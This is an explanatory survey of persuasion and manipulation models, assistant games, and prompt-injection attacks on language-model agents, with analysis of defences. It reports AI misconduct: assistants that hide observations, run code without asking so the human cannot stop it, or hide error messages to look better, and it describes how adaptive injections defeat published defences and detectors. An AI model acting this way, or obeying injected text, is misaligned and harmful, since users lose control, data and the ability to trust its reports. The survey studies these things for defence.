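A sender that misjudges the prior can lose its entire payoff. Suppose it believes that state 1 has probability 1/3, but the true probability, which the player knows, is 0.32. With x = 1/2, the player's belief after "1" is then about 0.485, so it never guesses 1. In *Learning to Persuade on the Fly*, Zu, Iyer and Xu (2021) therefore have the sender keep a set of plausible priors and use only rules that are persuasive for all of them. If the plausible range is 0.30 to 0.36, x must be at most 0.43. When the true prior is 1/3, the sender loses about 0.05 per round by being this cautious, and the loss shrinks as the range narrows. Regret grows like √T over T rounds, and Zu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors.

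Wu and colleagues extend this to MDPs with an algorithm that is pessimistic about the prior but optimistic about the value of actions it has rarely recommended. Its regret also grows like √T. The guarantee requires every action to be the player's best choice by a margin of at least D with probability at least p₀, and the bound is proportional to 1/(p₀D). In the guessing game, D is 1 and p₀ is 1/3. Using those values for an MDP with ten states, ten steps per episode, two actions and two values of θ, the bound is about 76,000√T, ignoring constants and logarithms. This bound is smaller than the largest possible loss only after about 58 million episodes.

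This sender knows the players' rewards from the start. *Markov Persuasion Processes* (Bacchiocchi, Stradi and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption, and the sender can no longer guarantee persuasive advice in every episode. If it sees rewards only for the actions players take, its regret is of order T^α and the total violation of persuasiveness is of order T^(1−α/2), where the sender chooses α between 1/2 and 1. Over a million episodes, again ignoring constants, α = 1/2 could mean a regret of 1,000 and a violation of about 32,000, while α = 2/3 could mean 10,000 of each. The paper proves that this trade-off is unavoidable.

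The violation measures how much the players lose by following bad advice. The model assumes that they follow it anyway, because they do not know their own rewards either and the average violation per episode tends to zero. But a player that appears only once, early in the learning period, can still lose by following the advice, because the guarantee that advice never hurts does not hold while the sender is learning.

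*Meta-Learning for Repeated Bayesian Persuasion* (2026) studies senders that face a series of related persuasion problems and can use what they learned in earlier ones.

### Why would the sender keep to its rule?

In the one-round guessing game, a sender that sees state 2 is supposed to recommend "2" half the time, but it would rather say "1". If nothing binds the sender, a rational player expects this, ignores the recommendation and guesses 2, so the sender earns 0. The sender therefore needs the player to trust its commitment. The promise of an honest second report has the same problem, since the sender already has what it wants by the time that report is due.

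Wu and colleagues suggest that reputation, ethics or law may hold a platform to its rule. Reputation can work if players see how the recommendations turn out. Under the optimal rule, half of the "1" recommendations are correct, compared with a third if the sender always says "1". Players who kept a shared record would soon notice the difference, but players who each appear once and keep no such record could not.

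It is also unclear why only the sender should be able to commit. If the player could commit first to guessing 1 only when the sender's rule makes state 1 certain, the sender would do best to report honestly. The player would then earn 1 and the sender 1/3. For every x between 0 and 1/2, the two payoffs add up to 4/3, so the sender and player are dividing a fixed sum. *Information Bargaining* (2025) treats persuasion as bargaining in which both sides can commit.

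The other important assumption is that the player updates correctly. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) shows how a sender can exploit a player that does not, using only true messages. Suppose the player initially assigns probability 1/3 to state 1, moves its belief halfway towards whatever state the sender announces, and draws no conclusion from silence. The sender announces state 1 many times when it is true, but announces state 2 only once when that is true. The player's belief in state 1 ends up near 1 when state 1 is true and at 1/6 when state 2 is true, for an average of about 4/9. A Bayesian player's average belief would have to remain at 1/3.

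### Lying about what one wants

A player may understand the environment perfectly and still be wrong about its opponent's goals. In *Inception*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2024) study a Markov game in which both sides know the transition probabilities and the player knows its own rewards, but the manipulator can lie about its own preferences, which they call an inception attack. For instance, bidders in an auction may misrepresent their intended bids to bring down the bids of others. McMahan and colleagues argue that lying about the manipulator's preferences is often easier than deceiving the player about its own rewards, because the player usually knows its own preferences but not its opponent's.

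From the false account, the player derives a set F of policies that it thinks the manipulator might use. It then chooses the policy π₁ that maximises

min over π₂ in F of V₁(π₁, π₂).

The manipulator knows F, so it can predict which policies the player might choose. It picks its own policy to maximise its true value against whichever of them is worst for it.

The next table gives their one-step example, with the manipulator's false claims in the last column. Both sides choose at the same time.

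| Player's action | Manipulator's action | Player earns | Manipulator really earns | Manipulator claims to earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | L | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| U | R | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| D | L | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | R | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the claims were true, R would strictly dominate L, earning the manipulator more whatever the player did. The player therefore expects R and chooses U. The manipulator then plays L and earns 5, while the player earns 0.

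The player chooses D in every Nash equilibrium of the true game, so the manipulator earns nothing. McMahan and colleagues call D and L the only equilibrium, but there are others in which the manipulator sometimes plays R. The same game can be used to compare lying with an honest commitment.

| What happens | Player earns | Manipulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium of the true game | 1/2 to 1 | 0 |
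| Manipulator commits to playing L with probability 0.49 | 0.51 | 2.45 |
| Player believes the false claims | 0 | 5 |
| Player distrusts all claims and picks U or D by a coin toss | 1/2 | At most 2.5 |

An honest commitment helps the manipulator but leaves the player with slightly more than the 1/2 it can guarantee itself, while the lie removes that excess.

### Finding a profitable lie

The manipulator can choose from infinitely many false reward functions, but dominant actions make the search manageable. A rational opponent never plays a strictly dominated action, so if the claimed rewards make one action dominant in each state, the player can make only one prediction. All claims that lead to the same prediction have the same effect. The manipulator can therefore choose the policy it wants the player to expect, then claim a reward for following that policy and no reward for departing from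 it.

The algorithm uses backward induction. In each state, it tries each action j that the manipulator might pretend to prefer. It finds the player's best replies to j, then uses a linear programme to find what the manipulator should actually do against the least favourable of them. It keeps the j that earns the manipulator most. In the example, pretending to prefer L leads to D and earns the manipulator 0, while pretending to prefer R leads to U and earns it 5. The number of cases to check is the product of the numbers of states, actions and steps, so the procedure takes polynomial time. With 100 states, five actions and ten steps, there are 5,000 cases.

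McMahan and colleagues state that this algorithm finds the best lie of its kind, but it can miss that lie when the game has several steps. Suppose the player can either end the game at once and take 0.5, leaving the manipulator with 0, or continue to a second step. In the second step, a player that expects L chooses D and expects to earn 1, while a player that expects R chooses U and expects to earn 0. The manipulator's true payoffs are 4 after D and 5 after U. The algorithm solves the second step first, so it picks the lie that leads to U. But the player then expects to earn 0 by continuing, so it takes the 0.5 and the manipulator earns 0. The lie that leads to D would have made the player continue and earned the manipulator 4. The algorithm fails here because a lie about a later step also affects what the player does earlier.

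### How long would the player believe it?

Persuasion and inception involve opposite assumptions about what the player knows. A persuaded player lacks a fact about the world, but it knows how the sender selects its messages and can discount them correctly. In an inception attack, the player may know every fact about the environment, but it accepts the false account without considering who might have spread it, so it can end up with less than it could have guaranteed by ignoring the account.

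If the game repeats and the player can see its opponent's actions, the first L disproves this belief, because a manipulator for whom R was strictly dominant would never play L. The player could then toss a coin in every later round and guarantee itself 1/2 each time. This cannot happen in the model because the player's policy depends only on the current state and its beliefs never change.

Even in a single round, a player can limit the damage by doubting the opponent's claim. Let q be the player's probability that an opponent making this claim really prefers R, and suppose the others are lying and will play L. Choosing U earns q on average and choosing D earns 1 − q, so a rational player acts on the claim only if q is at least 1/2. If q is accurate, the player averages at least 1/2 across all the opponents it meets, as much as the coin toss guarantees.

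Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2025), in *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games*, study a game on a grid in which the defender does not know which of several coarse maps the attacker is using. The attacker heads for a target and must behave the same way throughout each region of its map. Each map has a different weak point, so the defender tries to identify the map from the first part of the route before placing a barrier. The attacker commits to a strategy for each map, and the defender knows these strategies and updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem. In simulations, the attacker randomised its route to keep the defender unsure, and did significantly better than by taking the best direct route, which would have revealed its map.

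## An assistant that interferes with observations while sharing the human's goal

In models of persuasion, the sender usually wants something different from the player, but a manipulator can have reason to hide information even from a player whose goals it shares completely. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies this case, where the player is a human, the manipulator is an AI assistant, and both receive the same reward.

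In a partially observable assistance game (POAG), the human and the assistant both act at each step, and their actions together determine the next state. Each then receives its own observation, which may reveal only part of that state. They share a reward R(s, a_H, a_A; θ), which depends on the state, both actions and a parameter θ that describes the human's preferences. Only the human knows θ, so the assistant has to learn what she wants. Each side's policy chooses actions based on everything that side has seen and done, and a pair of policies is optimal if it maximises the expected discounted reward. Every optimal pair is a Nash equilibrium, because neither side can raise the expected reward by changing only its own policy. Finding an optimal pair is NEXP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the general problem.

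### What counts as interference

An assistant's action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the state and the reward but give the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if the human, without knowing the state, could produce the second from the first by discarding detail or adding noise, but could not do the reverse.

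Suppose the assistant in the guessing game can pass on a correct sensor reading, blank it out or reverse it. Under the definition, only blanking it out is interference, because a reversed reading, like a constant lie, is false but loses no information. Emmons and colleagues similarly avoid the word "deception", because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still assign correct probabilities to the possible states, although interference leaves her less certain.

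An assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with the human's observations if she plays optimally. In one example, the assistant installs CUDA, the software that lets programs run on Nvidia's graphics chips, on a machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, or do nothing and earn 0. Without a log, she does best to do nothing. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on first, which reveals any failure. The human then runs the experiment only after a success, and they earn 1/2 on average.

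The general proof is simple. If an optimal assistant interferes, we can replace the interfering action with the more informative one. The human can blur the new observation herself and then act exactly as before, so the reward cannot fall.

### Passing on what only the assistant knows

This argument fails if the assistant has private information, because the human can then learn something from what it chooses to hide. For example, suppose that only some of ten CUDA versions are available, and the human asks for a list of them. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, but it can only remove entries from the list. The human then installs one version, and both earn 1 if it is available and compatible.

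The best assistant removes every incompatible version, so the human can pick anything that remains and always earn a reward of 1. If she saw the full list, she would have to guess among the available versions. In the paper's formal model, where every combination with at least one suitable version is equally likely, she would be right only about 53% of the time. She doesn't need to know that the assistant has edited the list, so a naive player does as well here as an aware one.

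This seems to conflict with the earlier point that extra information never hurts an ideal reasoner on average. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by defining interference for whole policies as well as for single actions. Someone who knows only that the assistant removed version 7 has lost information, but someone who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions can infer that version 7 is incompatible or unavailable. Compared with the full list, the edited list loses some information about availability and adds some about compatibility.

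Every POAG provably has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant does not interfere at the level of its policy. For each step, the proof selects the optimal policy that leaves the human least uncertain about the state, measured by entropy. If a more informative policy had the same effects on the world, the human could blur the observations it gave her and earn as much as before. That policy would then also be optimal and leave her less uncertain, which contradicts the selection.

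The assistant also has no need to remove entries if it can send the human unlimited messages that take no time to read, because it can give her the full list and say which versions are compatible. But real messages take time to read and can be misunderstood, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter even for assistants that can write to their users.

### Finding out what the human wants

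The second incentive arises when the human has private information and chooses whatever gives her the best immediate reward. Suppose she must choose between two computers in a cluster. Each uses either graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs come from AMD or Intel. Choosing the brand she prefers earns a reward of 1. Later the assistant must choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her, and choosing the type she prefers earns 10.

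If both machines on offer are CPU machines, her choice shows which brand she prefers but not whether she would rather have a GPU. The assistant can instead make one of them look like a GPU machine and see which she picks. The table gives the average rewards for this situation, assuming her two preferences are independent and each is equally likely to go either way.

| What happens | First choice | Second choice | Total |
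|---|---|---|---|
| True display, human picks her favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| False display, human picks her favourite | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True display, human signals her preference by position | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True display, human states her preference | 1 | 10 | 11 |

In the third row, the human plays optimally without a separate way to communicate. She picks the first machine if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs, regardless of their brands. The assistant then has no reason to interfere, but the two must have agreed on this code beforehand, which Emmons and colleagues consider implausible. Messages from the assistant to the human do not help, because the missing information is her preference, which only she knows.

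In the last row, the human and the assistant can send each other unlimited messages. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies then involves no interference of either kind, even though the human takes her observations at face value and always picks the immediately best action. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows in a one-shot model that the human's best choice is always to report her preferences honestly, because the assistant is trying to maximise her payoff. Her best message may be different if the two keep interacting.

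An agreed code also makes learning faster. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a human and an assistant to learn to work together over T rounds. The pair's regret, measured against about 63% of the best achievable reward, grows like T^(3/4). It grows only like √T if they share a code from the start that links the human's sequences of actions to the assistant's policies.

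### Helping a human who makes mistakes

The third incentive can arise even when neither side has private information. Emmons and colleagues assume a Boltzmann-rational human, who picks an option with probability proportional to e^(β × expected reward), where β measures how reliably she chooses the better option. If two options differ by d in expected reward, she picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), so she makes more mistakes when the options are close.

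In their example, she has to choose between two settings for a command. One is worthless and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. After reading the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4. With β = 1, the average rewards are

- full manual: ½ × 7 × 0.999 + ½ × 1 × 0.731 ≈ 3.862;
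- summary: 4 × 0.982 ≈ 3.928.

The summary is interference because the human could have written it herself from the manual. It raises the reward by about 1.7% because it hides the cases where the choice hardly matters, and this human is careless in those cases. Emmons and colleagues suggest that a long manual is easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't take length into account.

The incentive disappears if the human always chooses the better option, since she then earns 4 either way. It also disappears if she chooses very unreliably. In this example, the full manual is better whenever β is below about 0.77, because it lets her avoid the worst mistakes. The appendix proves that for any single decision, more information does not hurt a Boltzmann-rational human when β is small enough. But for every positive β, one can scale the rewards so that the best assistant interferes. It is an open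 question whether real people behave like this, and the paper reports no tests with human subjects.

### Information conveyed and information destroyed

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two qualities, both random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees the first quality of every product, and the assistant sees the second quality of some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, and the human chooses among the rest by the quality she sees. The assistant does best by hiding the products with the lowest second quality, counting any second quality it doesn't see as 0.5.

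The experiments used 30,000 trials for each setting and varied β from 0.01 to 100. The table instead gives exact averages for two extreme cases that can be calculated directly. The human always picks the best product she can see in the first three columns of results, and picks at random in the last.

| Products hidden | Assistant sees 0 qualities | Assistant sees 2 | Assistant sees 5 | Assistant sees 2, human picks at random |
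|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 1.333 | 1.333 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.300 | 1.352 | 1.383 | 1.052 |
| 2 | 1.250 | 1.333 | 1.417 | 1.083 |
| 3 | 1.167 | 1.292 | 1.417 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.208 | 1.333 | 1.208 |

The simulations show the same pattern. When the assistant hides a product, the human can infer that it is probably poor, but she loses the information she had about it. An assistant with no private information should therefore hide nothing, and the more private information it has, the more it should hide, up to a point. If the human chooses almost at random, the assistant should hide all but one product, which makes the choice for her.

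Hiding products is still a crude way to communicate. If the assistant could tell a careful human all five of its numbers, they would earn about 1.477 on average, compared with at most 1.417 by hiding products.

### Shared goals and private knowledge

Much of the earlier theory combines two questions that these results separate, namely whether a manipulator alters what the player perceives and whether it tries to make the player fail. A zero-sum model such as the SA-MDP cannot represent this assistant, because the manipulator in such a model always tries to minimize the player's reward.

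The same is true of an assistant that avoids being switched off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. The human knows which of two operating systems she has, and the assistant knows which one the code was written for.

| Human's system | Reward for running old code | Reward for running new code |
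|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | 5 |

All four cases are equally likely, and not running the code earns 0. If the assistant always asks first, the human should allow the code only on version 2, and the two of them earn 1 on average. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, they earn 7/4 on average. This is the only optimal arrangement, and it takes away the human's chance to stop the old code.

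A shared goal does not guarantee a good result if the human misreads what the assistant does. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that knows whether a shelf is safe. Taking an item is worth 430 on average if the shelf is safe and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of danger, so she expects to gain 49 and would let the robot go ahead even if it asked for approval. Asking reduces the payoff by 100, so the robot doesn't ask, even when it knows that the shelf will collapse. If both understood that the robot asks only when there is danger, she would stop it when it asked, and they would lose 100 instead of 840.

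An assistant may also keep quiet because an opponent would hear its advice. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game with four equally likely states in which an assistant can advise a defender only in public. In two states, the defender can be sure of winning if it knows the state, and in the other two, the attacker can. Always revealing the state gives the defender a 1/2 chance of winning on average, the same as never revealing it. Revealing the state only when it favours the defender raises that chance to 3/4.

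### Telling help from harm

The human may be unable to tell whether an assistant is hiding things for her benefit. In the product game, suppose that a friendly assistant sees the quality of all five products and hides the two worst, while a hostile one hides the two best. The qualities are independent, so the human sees the same distribution of screens in both cases. She earns 1.417 on average with the friendly assistant and 1.083 with the hostile one. The hidden products give her no evidence about which assistant she has, so she can learn this only from how her purchases turn out.

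Emmons and colleagues show that the human's beliefs remain accurate on average if she starts with accurate probabilities for the assistant's possible policies. She lacks those probabilities for a new AI system. The theorems still help somewhat in judging a case. If the assistant could easily have explained itself and the human could have stated her preferences, it had no need to interfere with the observations of a human who chooses well. It might still have interfered harmlessly, since the theorems guarantee only that some optimal pair of policies avoids interference.

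There is also reason to expect harmful cases. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It proves that if the judges see only part of what happened, training can produce a system that makes its performance look better than it is, for instance by hiding error messages. *Scalably Solving Assistance Games* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents assistance games as a way to remove such incentives. That is reasonable for the incentive to hide errors to win approval, but the three incentives above remain. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that telling strategic deception from simpler behaviour requires claims about a system's beliefs and goals, and that those of current language models may not be definite enough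 to support such claims.

Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants should disclose when they interfere with observations and let users override the interference. This helps when the assistant is honest, but a hostile one could leave things out of its disclosures.

Another approach is to limit what the assistant can influence. In *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), a designer asks an AI which patients to treat without knowing whether the AI is friendly or hostile. The designer gains 1 for treating a patient who needs it and loses 1 for treating one who doesn't. Since 40% of patients need treatment, a designer without advice treats nobody and earns 0. Suppose the AI may use an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and the smaller group contains exactly those who need treatment. A friendly AI reports this, and the designer earns 0.4 per patient. A hostile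 AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment but two-thirds of the larger group do. That report also implies an overall rate of 40%, so the designer cannot detect the lie, treats the larger group and loses 0.6 per patient.

The designer can reduce this risk by choosing an attribute that singles out only a few patients. If 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute separates 1% from the rest, a hostile AI can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1%. It cannot make the designer treat the other 99%, because at most about a quarter of them can need treatment. A friendly AI can then add no more than 0.01 per patient, so the designer gives up most of the possible benefit but does not need to know whether the AI is friendly or hostile.

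## Language-model agents that read content written by an attacker

A language-model agent is a program built around a language model, trained partly by reinforcement learning, that carries out requests by opening pages, reading files and running other software. An agent that manages someone's email has to read messages from strangers. In a prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions into something the agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example involving the agent in the company's browser, Atlas. A user asked for an out-of-office reply. While working on the request, the agent opened an email that a test attacker had planted, and it sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

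### The five questions applied

*Channel.* The observation is a pair (u, x). The attacker can write the text x but cannot change u, which contains the user's request and everything else the agent observes. The perturbation set B(s) therefore contains every pair with the true u and any text x. Most of the earlier defences assume that a false observation lies close to the true one, which need not hold here. If x is 50 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process) and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible texts, too many to check each one to find the worst.

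The planted email is a perception attack in the sense that it leaves the user's accounts, files and wishes as they were. But it resembles the attack by the robot that won by lying down, because the email really is in the inbox and the agent sees it correctly.

*Goal.* The attacker usually wants something specific, such as a document or a payment, so the game is general-sum, as it is when a manipulator has its own reward. The attacker may even want the agent to complete the user's task, because a user who receives the expected answer has little reason to look further. *Learning to Inject* (2026) rewards its attacker both for getting the injected action carried out and for letting the user's original task succeed.

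Developers teach their agents that injections exist, so the agent is an aware player, though it does not know which text is hostile. The attack happens at deployment. The attacker is limited by where it can write, how often it can try, and how much of the agent's response it can see.

### Text that gives orders

In the earlier models, a false report does harm by changing the player's beliefs about the state. An attacker's email can do that too, for example by misstating a price, but it can also change the agent's goal. The agent therefore has to work out which passages contain instructions it should follow. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists system messages, developers, users and online content as sources of instructions, and describes training models to prioritize instructions from the most trusted sources.

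Ranking the sources does not settle every case. If a user asks the agent to handle the requests in an inbox, the agent has to follow instructions in emails to do the task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of successful attacks that never told the agent to abandon its task. Some presented the harmful action as a routine step that the task required, and others imitated messages from the system's operator. These are still false reports, about what the task requires or who is speaking, and an agent that believes them can do what the attacker wants while trying to obey its user.

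The formal model also fits these agents poorly because nobody has written down the agent's utility. Someone who asks for a summary of unread emails has not said how much it matters that their tax documents stay private. Without a reward r(s, a), developers cannot compute a worst-case value or measure regret. Instead, they list outcomes that count as failures, such as sending data to a stranger, and report the attack success rate, which is how often attacks cause one of those outcomes. That rate may not count an email that only slants the summary.

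### Attackers that learn

A deployed agent has a fixed policy, so its attacker faces an ordinary MDP, as in the attacks on fixed policies described earlier. In *Learning to Inject*, the state is the attacker's goal, the user's task and the tokens written so far, and each action adds one token. When the text is complete, the researchers run the agent on it and score the result as a single final reward. The agent's behavior affects the attacker's problem only through this reward.

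A reward that comes only at the end and is usually zero is hard to learn from. The attacker in *PISmith* (2026) sends texts to a defended model without seeing inside it. For each task, it writes a group of K texts and learns by comparing their scores. If each text has a 1% chance of working and K is 16, all 16 fail 85% of the time, and the attacker learns nothing from comparing them.

OpenAI gives its attacker more information. Before committing to a text, the attacker can test it in a simulator that returns the agent's full reasoning and actions, then revise it and try again. Outsiders cannot see that reasoning, so the company hopes to find attacks before they do. Its attacker learned to steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that human testers had not reported. The company then trained the agent against these attacks, similar to the alternating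 training described earlier, and released the new version to all Atlas users. It gave no success rates, and a spokesperson declined to say whether successful injections had measurably fallen, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*.

By July 2026, OpenAI was training the attacker and a varied group of defenders at the same time. In *GPT-Red*, the attacker earns a reward for causing a failure, and a defender earns one for resisting *and* completing its original task, so a defender that refuses everything earns no reward. In a test on GPT-5.1, the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios held out from training, compared with 13% for human testers.

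It also attacked a working vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. The attacker practised on a simulated copy, and its finished attack then made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50 as well, and cancel another customer's order. So an attacker can exploit a fixed agent without knowing exactly how the agent works, provided it can practise on a close enough copy.

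OpenAI used the finished attacker to train GPT-5.6. One family of attacks that worked on GPT-5.1 up to 95% of the time or more works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the version that most of the published tests cover.

### How often attacks succeed

Success rates mean little without the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported these figures from Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on testing a model) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. In the computer-use test, the agent operates programs through their usual graphical interfaces.

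| Task | Attempts | Added safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 1 | No | 17.8% |
| Computer use | 200 | No | 78.6% |
| Computer use | 200 | Yes | 57.1% |
| Coding | 200 | No | 0% |

The figures for 200 attempts are 11/14 and 8/14, so there were probably only 14 scenarios, and the safeguards probably changed the outcome in three of them. The difference between computer use and coding is too large to be a chance result of having so few scenarios.

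Repeated prompt-injection attempts do not have independent chances of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates against an older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates after ten and 100 attempts would be 38% and 99%. Some scenarios must therefore be much harder to break than others, and an attacker who can choose among targets will look for the easy ones.

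The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark of indirect injections, which arrive in third-party content. The next table shows how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeded. The Claude figures come from The Decoder, and the others from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026).

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
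| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |

The two companies may not have used the same set of attacks, so it is safer to compare models within a company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next release, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the external benchmark. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. That finding comes from a different test, but many injections also rely on false claims of authority.

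Browser agents have improved quickly. VentureBeat reported that 31.5% of attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder reported that none succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, though if those scenarios were a random sample, the true rate could still be up to about 2.3%. Newer models are not always more robust. VentureBeat found that on one OpenAI test of connected apps, a newer model scored 0.963 for robustness, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4.

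Measured failure rates depend heavily on the attacker. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks written by GPT-Red, in which the user is the attacker, but on 3.77% of the indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The OpenAI card gives an indirect rate of 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, an 18-fold improvement. On Gray Swan's attacks, the improvement was only about threefold. A likely reason for the gap is that OpenAI trained Astra against the same kind of attacker it used in its own test. Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks date from contests held before Astra's release, so even the 8.5% failure rate does not reflect attacks by people who had studied Astra.

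### Attackers that adapt

As with the players tested earlier, a defence that scores well against known attacks may still fail against new ones, and here the attacker can choose any text after the developer has settled on a defence. If the defence stops 99% of the texts that some generator produces, an attacker who tries 500 of them at random on a private copy of the agent has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that works, and only has to send that one.

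Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Some targeted prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around a model's rules. Attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences that make the user's request more prominent, the attack success rate rose from as little as 1% on a standard set of attacks to over 95%. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on known kinds of attack, it rose from 2% to 96%. Separate programs that screen text for injections did little better. Tuned attacks got past three of the four more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time.

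The defence MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions again, the outside text must have caused them. A search for attack texts that used no information about MELON still beat it 76% of the time, because it found, by chance, texts that took effect only in the real run. When the search was given a description of MELON, it adapted to produce such texts and succeeded 95% of the time.

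These attackers had plenty of computing power, and some of them could see a detector's confidence score, so an ordinary criminal might succeed less often. The models date from 2025, but the explanation should still hold for later ones because the same thing happened with image classifiers. Training classifiers on a fixed set of altered images failed against new ones. Searching for the most harmful alteration during training helped, but only for the kinds of alteration included in the search. OpenAI's self-play also searches for attacks during training, which may be why its agents have improved so much, but it too helps only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

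People were still better attackers than the automated search in 2025. On a subset of the tests, the search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them. Nine months later, GPT-Red did better than people, with a success rate of 84% against their 13%, although the two comparisons used different targets and different people.

### Training the agent or limiting the damage

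The argument for training is that it lets the agent keep doing its work. An agent that ignores everything outsiders write, like the player in the guessing game that always guesses 2, cannot read email. A well-trained agent can use a stranger's message as information without obeying instructions in it, in any program. *GPT-Red* reports that the added robustness did not reduce ordinary capabilities or make the model refuse more legitimate requests.

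But training does not stop every attack. At a success rate of 0.21% per attempt, about 2,100 of a million hostile messages would still succeed. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to concentrate on reducing the impact of attacks, Tech Digest reported.

Limits on the agent's actions reduce the harm an attack can do, whatever the text contains. An agent that is not logged in to a bank cannot empty the account, even if it follows instructions in a malicious email. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out where they can, check its requests for confirmation, and give it narrow tasks. Software outside the model can also enforce some limits. According to Blockchain News, when OpenAI's Safe Url check detects that an agent is about to send conversation data to a third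 party, it shows the user the data and blocks the transfer unless the user agrees.

A limit is weaker if the model has to apply it itself, because an attack on the model may also disable the limit. OpenAI tested a written policy telling its agents when to ask for approval. In workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, the policy cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra leaked data at about the same rate without the policy (4.3%) as with it (4.5%). These tests measured carelessness more than resistance to an attacker, who would have a reason to argue that no approval was needed.

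Agents can also undo existing limits. Since 1995, browsers have stopped one website from reading another's data. An agent that works across several sites for its user can read data from all of them, and University of Washington researchers found that in four of seven browsers with such agents, an injection on one page could expose data from another site. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) concludes that this protection is now only as good as the agent's resistance to injection.

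Limits on an agent's actions make it less useful. A user who has to approve every step might as well do the task themselves, and may stop reading the requests. Limits also cannot prevent harm through actions the user wants, such as when a false review leads the agent to buy the wrong product. This is the ordinary problem of false reports, and only better judgement or a second source of information helps.

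Training an agent to recognise attacks and capping what it can spend support each other. Suppose that acting on an emailed request is worth $1 when the request is genuine, and that one request in 1,000 is an attack that the agent fails to recognise. If an attack can cost $5,000, acting loses about $4 per request on average, so the agent should ask first. If the agent can spend at most $50, acting gains about $0.95 on average. Better training reduces the number of attacks the agent misses, and a tighter cap reduces the loss from each one. Either can make it reasonable to let the agent act alone.
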